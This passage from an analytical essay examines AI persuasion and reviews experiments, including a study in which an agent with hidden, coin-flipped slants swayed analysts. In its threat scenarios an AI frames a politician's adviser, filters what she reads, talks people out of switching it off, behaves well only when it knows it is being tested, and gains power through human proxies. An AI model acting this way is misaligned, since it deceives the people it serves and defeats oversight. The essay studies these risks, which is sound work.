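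The politician's mistake is to treat these sources as independent. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the adviser is disloyal, then receives six reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds of disloyalty by 3⁶, or 729, which raises the probability to about 88 per cent. If all six repeat a single report, they multiply the odds only by three, which raises it to about 3 per cent. If the AI would have produced the same reports whether or not he was loyal, they are not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 1 per cent.

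An AI system needs access to do any of this. Passwords and identity checks still protect most of the channels people use, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* predicts more of these barriers as AI becomes more powerful. But they won't keep out an assistant that the politician's own office has installed. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that governments are installing such assistants quickly, and cites the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the Grok model would join Google's on the Pentagon's network.

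### Why people in charge might not discount the advice

The politician in the story once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, so she learned to listen to the AI. That experience has nothing to do with the AI's accusation against her adviser, and it would give her just as much reason to believe any other claim the AI made. She also has rivals who trust their own AI systems, and she'll fall behind them if she double-checks everything.

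She could check a sample of the advice, but she would probably miss a single lie. If she receives a thousand pieces of advice in a year and has time to check fifty, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing a lie that looks like the rest. Questioning the system may not help. MIT Sloan reported on a study in which consultants tried to validate a language model's output, and the model argued harder for its suggestions, even when they were wrong.

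One reader of the essay replied that governments already have advisers like this. Human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats that their own field studies, and many have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. These advisers have quite a bit of influence but haven't destroyed any democracies, and the reader expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size. The reader made an exception for situations so confusing that decision-makers couldn't follow them even with advisers arguing on both sides. The reader also asked what catastrophic thing an AI system could convince people of that a human adviser couldn't.

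The essayist answered that human advisers have done little harm because each reaches few decision-makers, who still judge for themselves whether the adviser is right and what he stands to gain, and who also talk to people who disagree with him. An AI system that served as both adviser and executive assistant would also summarise those people's documents. The essayist had no particular catastrophe in mind, but thought that many small decisions, such as whom to fire, could add up to one. The reader accepted that people would be tempted to defer to such a capable system, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

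The comparison with human advisers seems right as long as the AI is one of several advisers, but it fails when the decision-maker hears from the others only through the AI. An outsider can check for this by finding out whether a minister still reads the original memos and meets the people who wrote them.

The reader also has a point about the word "manipulation", since a minister who defers to an honest and competent system isn't being manipulated. But she would follow bad advice just as readily, like the trusting patients in the earlier example, so anyone who secretly changed the system's instructions could manipulate her through it without any special talent. Making models less persuasive would do little to prevent this. It would help more if she could tell which systems to trust, and *Risks from AI persuasion* lists learning to recognise manipulative systems as one possible intervention.

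### Whether the truth wins out

People can check an AI system's lies against the facts. The accused adviser can defend himself, journalists can look into who wrote the think tank's report, and an AI system loses the trust it depends on if someone catches it lying. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a broader version of this objection from the essayist's friend, who thinks the market for power is mostly efficient. On this view, rivals quickly close any easy route to power, just as traders quickly use up any easy profit on a stock exchange. People notice that something strange is going on and push back, unlike software, which stays open to an attack until somebody repairs it.

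*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* replies with the example of tobacco executives, who kept insisting that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. The truth prevailed, but only after decades, and many people died in the meantime. A politician can fire her adviser in an afternoon, before the truth comes out. The AI may also filter what she reads so that she never sees his defence, and if he protests in person, she will weigh his account against all the others she has heard.

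There is a little experimental evidence on whether the truth wins out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the truth had no obvious advantage in those conversations. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and nobody argued the other side. People who say the truth wins out usually mean that it wins after a long argument between opposing sides, which the experiments didn't test.

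A second AI system that the politician trusted equally could expose the first, if it could see the lie and had some reason to report it. But copies of one model might make the same mistakes, and systems with different goals might still cooperate against her. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs may become highly correlated with those of the machines. Even if the second system exposed the lie, the politician might stop trusting both systems, believe whichever one she preferred, or dismiss the lie as a typical AI mistake.

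People can improve these odds. In a line of research called AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A government could also refuse to give all the copies of its assistant a large shared memory, which would make it harder for them to coordinate a story. Whether rivals cancel the effect therefore depends a good deal on how institutions set up their advisers, so the fifth premise is the easiest of the six for institutions to make false.

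### Whether any system would want to

Caplan (2016) posted a reply in which Yudkowsky asked him which steps in the case for dangerous AI he denied. The first step was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal, good or bad. If that is true, a highly intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have good intentions, and for many goals it would help the AI to have the people in charge on its side.

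The thesis is only that a capable system with bad aims is possible. Caplan objects that nobody would build one. In the 80,000 Hours interview he gave less than a 1 per cent chance that by 2060 there would be machines with goals of their own that their makers couldn't edit, because people want machines they can control. He wasn't worried that AI systems might come to outnumber people, since machines already outnumber him and nearly all do what he wants. He thought somebody could switch off any that misbehaved.

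An off switch only helps if the person holding it is willing to use it, and a manipulative system would try to persuade that person not to. Caplan's confidence in the switch therefore depends on his belief that words have little power. An AI could also manipulate people without having goals of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that a foreign government could tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty. Burtell and Woodside describe a more ordinary possibility, in which companies have an incentive to avoid AI systems that state obvious falsehoods but not ones that state plausible falsehoods their users won't catch. Caplan said he worries about the people who own dangerous machines, and some of those owners would find a manipulative adviser useful.

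### A weaker version

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system could gain power even if it were only slightly more persuasive than a human. It would find ambitious people to act as its proxies, help all of them, and concentrate on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years before he was able to take advantage of a war, and an AI system could also wait for an opportunity. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if it backed fifty people and each independently had a 4 per cent chance of reaching high office, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. In practice their chances might not be independent, since one scandal might end all their careers.

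The system could also look for people who are easy to sway. The essay cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots and some of them wreck their lives. It predicts that more ordinary people will become susceptible as models improve, though this is a guess. It also predicts that the heads of AI companies will be unusually easy targets, because they tend to be optimistic about AI and, like everyone, are biased towards things they helped to make.

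This weaker version of the argument doesn't require an AI to be much more persuasive than the best humans, and it hardly depends on persuasiveness continuing to grow with ability. It could hold even if most officials discounted the AI's advice properly, as long as a few didn't. It still requires that the AI reach many people, that rivals fail to cancel its effect, and that the AI have a reason to manipulate. It also adds the premise that the people the AI sways have power or can get it. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all the premises hold would be 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, for the original six and 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, for the weaker version's four.

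The new premise weakens the argument, because the people who are easiest to sway are seldom in charge of anything. Rivals are also a bigger problem for this version. A lie told to one minister might stay between her and her assistant, but if a system approaches thousands of people, some of them will publish the conversations. The essay answers that revolutions are common and that several dictators kept power for life, so the market for power can't be very efficient. These examples show that the market sometimes fails, but they don't show that anyone can predict when, and the essay admits that most people who seek such power fail. One of its readers thought that AI might even spread power more evenly, by giving many more people the means to compete for it.

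### What experiments can test

Experimenters can already test whether more capable models are more persuasive by giving different models the same task. They can also test whether a model beats the best humans they can hire, but they can't find out how much more persuasive a system could be, since that would take a better persuader than anyone has built. They can't test Caplan's limit either, because no ethics board would approve an attempt to talk volunteers into killing themselves.

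Researchers can partly test the advantages of an AI adviser. They could let one work with volunteers for months and read their email, then compare it with an adviser that knows nothing about them. To see whether people discount the AI's advice enough, they can measure how much its slant affects them, as in the phone-plan example. But volunteers with little at stake may behave differently from ministers, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that lies to a real minister about her staff.

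Experimenters can also give people two advisers with opposite slants and measure how much their effects cancel out. But they can't compare the same country over ten years with and without its press, courts and opposition, so the claim that truth wins in the long run will have to rest on historical evidence.

Tests can show whether a current model manipulates people when told to, and whether it ever does so unprompted. They provide much less evidence about the aims of later models, which will be trained differently. A system that intended to manipulate people would also have good reason to behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested.

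## How persuasive AI systems are in conversation

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, a participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, has a typed conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rates the statement again. Other participants chat about something non-political instead, which shows how far opinions drift without persuasion. The persuader's effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

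### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders who could earn money by persuading people. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't pick a flattering analysis later. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

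The study's human persuaders came from four groups. A baseline group of 132 ordinary online workers was joined by the best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a three-week persuasion tournament. The third group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

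The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human groups argued the same ones. They had three weeks' notice, and the researchers paid them £30 an hour for about eight hours of preparation. In every group except the ordinary workers, the four most persuasive people won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, about £8 on average, which was larger the more effective they were relative to the AI.

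The AI systems were commercial models from several developers, with instructions to argue from facts and evidence. They beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
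| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

A 95 per cent interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. No interval in the last column includes zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the AI's lead. The AI led the champion debaters by 4.6 points, slightly more than the 3.6 points by which the debaters led ordinary online workers.

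Averages could conceal a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers also estimated each human's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, moved people about 9.9 points, while the AI moved them 13.9 in the same two experiments. The method behind that figure pulls everyone towards their group's average, which might hide a star. But when the researchers dropped this adjustment, only three of 318 estimates came out significantly above the AI's, fewer than chance alone would produce. (The 43 coached debaters count twice among the 318, once before coaching and once after.)

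Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the human groups.

### More information, faster

The debaters then got a second chance. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and read what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. Measured within the debaters' own experiments, the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with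 the AI's average over three experiments.)

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater would and keep its messages about as short, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

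This is the best available evidence on why the AI is more persuasive. Message for message, the models apparently argue about as well as a coached champion debater, but are more persuasive because they fit far more into the same conversation. The handicap cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and of how well they felt understood by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in how persuasive they were.

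Still, nobody knows why more claims help. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about the claims. The first two are ordinary persuasion, as long as the claims are true. The third comes closer to exploiting a weakness, because anyone can write a long list for a bad cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also raises the possibility that long, instant replies give people less chance to think of objections. The handicap changed both length and speed, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

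### The political experiments of December 2025

The idea that information is what persuades people came from Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier and larger study comparing models of different sizes, published in Science in December 2025. The study covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models moved people 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points, or 27 per cent further, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that psychologists had recommended did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

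Telling a model to use facts helped about as much as picking the best of a dozen replies did for freely available models, and several times as much as giving the model personal information about the participant. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations added almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that picking the best reply also raised the effect of a small model, of the kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one version of GPT-4o. So a developer's control over its largest models wouldn't stop other people from getting persuasive AI.

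The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instruction, training and personal information could shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start.

In a companion study in Nature, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for the study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates. They told the chatbots to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Chatbots that supported a participant's own candidate strengthened the participant's view only slightly, while those that supported the opponent had larger effects.

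*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 people two months before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous elections. In Canada, with 1,530 participants, and in Poland, with 2,118, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. One plausible reason for the smaller American effects is that nearly all Americans had made up their minds about Trump by the late summer of 2024. People had much less invested in most of the policy questions in the Science study.

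These effects fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the Science study, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift. Rand told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that about a third of the American election effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* resurveyed 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it is fairly clear evidence that one conversation with an AI still has a small effect months later.

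### What happened to accuracy

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to check 466,769 claims made by the persuading models, and it rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. They had first confirmed on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

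The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent (about seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

The experiments suggest that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand's explanation, in Waldron, is that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, which would make the falsehoods a by-product of the number of facts requested.

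People don't seem to notice false claims. In the expert study, participants rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Within a single conversation, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In the election study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite the instruction to be factual. Rand thinks the models reproduce a pattern in their training data, since many studies have found that right-leaning material online is less accurate. These fact-checks would not detect a chatbot that misled people with true claims, as in the plane crash example.

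The experiments leave little doubt that AI systems can influence people in conversation. Most of this influence looks like ordinary, one-sided persuasion, but some of it doesn't. Someone who changes her mind because of seven false claims has been misled, whether or not the model could be said to intend it.

### From points to votes

The share of people who change their choice after a 10-point shift depends on how many were already close to changing, so it isn't necessarily 10 per cent.

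Suppose 1,000 voters oppose a candidate and each rates her somewhere below 50 on the scale. Half of them can't stand her and give ratings between 0 and 10. The ratings of the other 500 are spread evenly between 10 and 50, which puts 12.5 voters on each point of the scale. Assume that everyone who talks to the chatbot moves up by the same amount, and that people vote for the candidate once their rating passes 50. Then

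number who switch = shift in points × voters per point just below 50

At 12.5 voters per point, a 10-point shift wins over 125 voters and a 3.9-point shift wins over about 49. If only a third of the smaller shift lasts a month, about 16 of the 1,000 would still vote for her.

The distribution is invented, and the number of voters won over depends heavily on it. If 900 of the voters strongly disliked the candidate and only 100 were spread over the rest of the range, the same 10-point shift would win over just 25. The number also depends on the assumption that everyone moves equally. An average shift of 10 points could come from 200 people who each move 50 points and 800 who don't move at all, and then nearly all of the 200 would switch.

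The first set of assumptions is close to what participants reported. When asked how they would vote if the election were that day, roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles switched, and about one in 25 Americans, according to Rand. This gives about 0.1 for Canada and Poland and 0.04 for the United States on the measure of control described earlier, assuming that nobody switches after a chatbot has argued for the candidate they already preferred. These values are far below one, but smaller shifts have decided close elections.

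Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, is more doubtful that the chatbots would change votes. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, she argues that the American chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. These people may still vote as they would have before.

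### From opinions to actions

A fair criticism of most of this research is that participants can say they would vote differently without having to act on it. Two sets of experiments have tried to address this.

In the last of the expert study's four experiments, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each one talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, which should have given them an advantage. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person (interval 1.5 to 11.6), while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but the true ratio could be quite different because the canvassers' interval is wide.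 The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1). When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

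This answers the complaint, but it also counts against the explanation based on information. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In the second study, telling the model to use facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting it mix several techniques increased signing by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest relationship.

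They suggest that the two effects work on different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Getting people to act may largely involve finding those who already agree and prompting them. If so, an AI system trying to get something approved might do best with an official already inclined to approve it, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss this.

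Giving a signature or a pound is a small sacrifice, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's arguments work as well when acting on them would require a large one.

### Outside the laboratory

The researchers paid everyone in these experiments to read what a chatbot wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because it isn't clear that people would put up with a long, fact-heavy political argument in their own time. Participants in the Science study did stay for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two and still collected their fee. But they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone looking at their phone on a bus.

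Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people, but he thinks this is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the price of running a chatbot would suggest, presumably because most of the money goes on reaching people. Simon concludes in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI won't significantly shape election results in the near future, and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger.

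The election results support him on settled views, since the effect in the United States was less than half the effect in Canada and Poland. The worked example shows how much attention matters. If only one opposing voter in twenty talked to a campaign's chatbot, the 49 switchers in every 1,000 would fall to two or three, and after a month there might be one left.

His argument is weaker when people come to the AI themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. The developer of a popular assistant therefore already has the attention that a campaign would have to buy. Separate experiments test whether such an assistant could influence people's choices through ordinary advice at work, without arguing for anything.

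The other usual objections seem less serious. Participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but it's hard to see why they would still be doing so months later. All the conversations were typed, and humans, especially the canvassers, may be more convincing in person. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing.

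In these experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than humans in short typed conversations between strangers. This partly supports one premise of the argument about people in charge, that AI can exceed human skill at persuasion, but none of the experiments measures sustained pressure on officials or executives. Participants had at most ten exchanges on one subject, with nothing at stake beyond an opinion, a signature or a pound. An official deciding whether to release a system has a reputation to protect and colleagues to ask, and she may also talk to the same assistant every day for a year. Daily contact could renew an effect that otherwise fades within months, or it could teach her to recognise the assistant's habits and discount them. Researchers have not yet tested which happens, even with ordinary participants.

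## Influence that people do not notice

Someone who argues with a chatbot about immigration at least knows that an argument is going on, but most uses of AI systems involve no argument. An assistant can still affect what people decide when they ask it for help, by recommending one way to finish a report, choosing which running shoes to show them, or taking their side in every quarrel for months.

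### Fifty analysts and a coin

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment on advice at work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts use agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts some data and had them analyse it with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. All the analysts had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to work out what causes what.

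Their client was a made-up farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, adds that about 40 per cent of members had signed up and the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent. But the board hadn't said what it meant by productivity.

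The analysts had to decide that for themselves. They could measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms that had joined directly with those that had not, adjusting for differences between them, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They also had to choose whether to estimate the effect on all members or only on those who had joined, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

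An expert could defend either option in each case, yet each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an invented example, farms with an adviser grow 6 per cent more per hectare but spend 4 per cent more to do it, so their crop per unit of cost rises by only about 2 per cent (1.06 ÷ 1.04 = 1.019). The service passes the board's test on crop per hectare but fails it on crop per unit of cost, even though both calculations are correct.

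For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers didn't tell the analysts about the slant, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no analyst suspected it.

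The analysts chose the option that their agent favoured in 86 per cent of the decisions.

### From 86 per cent to 0.72

That figure makes the agent look more influential than it was, because an analyst who ignored it completely would still agree with a coin half the time. To find the effect of the slant, call the two options A and B. The agent favours each of them half the time, so

agreement = ½ × P(chooses A | agent favours A) + ½ × P(chooses B | agent favours B)

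Anyone who doesn't choose B chooses A, so the last probability equals 1 − P(chooses A | agent favours B). Putting that in gives

agreement = ½ + ½ × [P(chooses A | agent favours A) − P(chooses A | agent favours B)]

The difference in square brackets is the effect of the slant, the same quantity as in the phone-plan example. Rearranging,

effect of the slant = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

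Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same value, 72 percentage points. If no analyst did the opposite of what the agent recommended, then 72 per cent of the choices followed the agent and the other 28 per cent would have been the same either way. Half of that 28 per cent matched the coin by luck, which brings the total share of choices that matched it to 86 per cent.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives both options for each decision, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the agreement for each one. The last column shows the formula's result.

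| Decision | Options | Agreement with the agent | Effect of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% | 0.84 |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 0.80 |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or direct comparison with adjustments | 82% | 0.64 |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% | 0.62 |

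These values are far above the figure of about 0.1 for Canadian and Polish voters who talked to a chatbot about an election. But the voters already supported a candidate, while many of the analysts probably had no opinion about how to weight farms until the agent brought it up. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

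The results for analysts who did have a prior view are therefore more informative. When the agent argued against an analyst's stated preference, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. When it agreed, the analyst switched 6 per cent of the time, which shows how often people changed their minds anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 percentage points. That estimate rests on at most a few dozen decisions, since the agent usually spoke first, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

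Expertise gave no clear protection. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably changed the size of the effect. But an experiment with 50 people would miss a moderate difference between experienced researchers and beginners, so experience may still help somewhat.

### The final recommendation

The agent's fifth slant, on what the board should do, had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service to every farm, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended that, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports the researchers' explanation that the analysts had less left to decide by this point, because they already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with.

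The evidence that this last slant had any effect is weak. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.069 in the main analysis and 0.037 in a simpler one that didn't adjust for analysts' characteristics. Both analyses count only effects in the expected direction, which makes a low p-value easier to get. With about 25 analysts on each side, the margin of error on the 18-point difference is very roughly 28 points either way, so the true effect could be zero, or it could be more than twice the estimate.

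The agent influenced the recommendation indirectly, by influencing the estimate. An analyst who compares her estimate with the threshold is reasoning correctly at that step, but a coin flip helped to set the estimate. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each analyst's recommendation using only the coin flips for the four earlier decisions. Among analysts who recommended either extending or closing the service, they got 82 per cent right, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have got 61 per cent. This analysis was exploratory and should be repeated with new data, but it fits the rest of the results well.

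A reviewer who checks only the last step in a decision will miss most of the influence. For example, a minister's aide who wanted to close a programme wouldn't need to argue for closing it if he could choose how to measure its success.

### Whether the analysts noticed

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. Seventy-seven per cent repeated one of the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

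The 15 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statistician asked why she used difference-in-differences will normally give her reasons for using it, not the name of the colleague who suggested it. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Better evidence that they misjudged the agent's influence is that, according to Obozrevatel, it was about as strong among those who considered the recommendation their own as among those who credited the agent. Analysts who followed every slant were also just as confident as the rest. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence. That holds at least for these analysts, whose answers were barely related to how much the slants chosen by coin flip had influenced them.

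People misjudged this kind of influence long before they had AI assistants. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices swayed their valuations as strongly as they swayed students' valuations. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. Psychologists call this effect, in which the first figure mentioned pulls later estimates towards it, anchoring. An AI agent that speaks first also sets an anchor, and it supplies reasons that people can later give as their own.

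### Whether the agent manipulated them

新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describing this as classic subconscious manipulation. TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual autonomy.

The objection is sound as far as the arguments go. They were honest, the analysts could inspect them, and most would have withstood a colleague's scrutiny, so this was persuasion. But an assistant's recommendation also works as evidence. An analyst who thinks "it has looked at the data and prefers this measure" takes the preference as a sign that the measure is better. In this experiment it was no such sign, because a coin toss decided which measure the agent praised. To the extent that analysts relied on the preference and not on the arguments, the experiment misled them. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether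 participants "were persuaded or went along", so the share of each is unknown.

The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying its influence came from "making the case for only one option". Its choice of facts depended on which side it favoured, so by the test for truthful advisers described earlier, the facts were there partly to sway the analyst. Lawyers also select facts this way, but everyone in court knows whom they represent.

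Accepting the suggestion may also have been reasonable. An analyst who sees little difference between two defensible options loses nothing obvious by taking the suggested one and finishing sooner. The 0.72 would then reflect indifference as much as deference. This doesn't explain the analysts who had stated a preference and then dropped it, although some of them may not have cared much either.

The experiment also doesn't show that analysts would follow an agent into an error, since both options were always acceptable and the agent was instructed to yield to clear evidence. Other research suggests that many people would. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong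 said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants weren't experts working in their own field, who might have caught more of the errors. But in a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, cited by The Transmitter, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer-aided detection tool.

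Herdağdelen and colleagues state several limits. They made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure them, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller. They tested one model on one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard against choosing a convenient analysis later.

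They also don't regard the study as a case against using agents. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without one. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. These 11 were less experienced on average and had picked their own group, so it is unclear how much of the difference the agent caused. But if it caused even part of it, analysts would make more mistakes in an organisation that banned agents to protect their independence.

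### Choosing what to show

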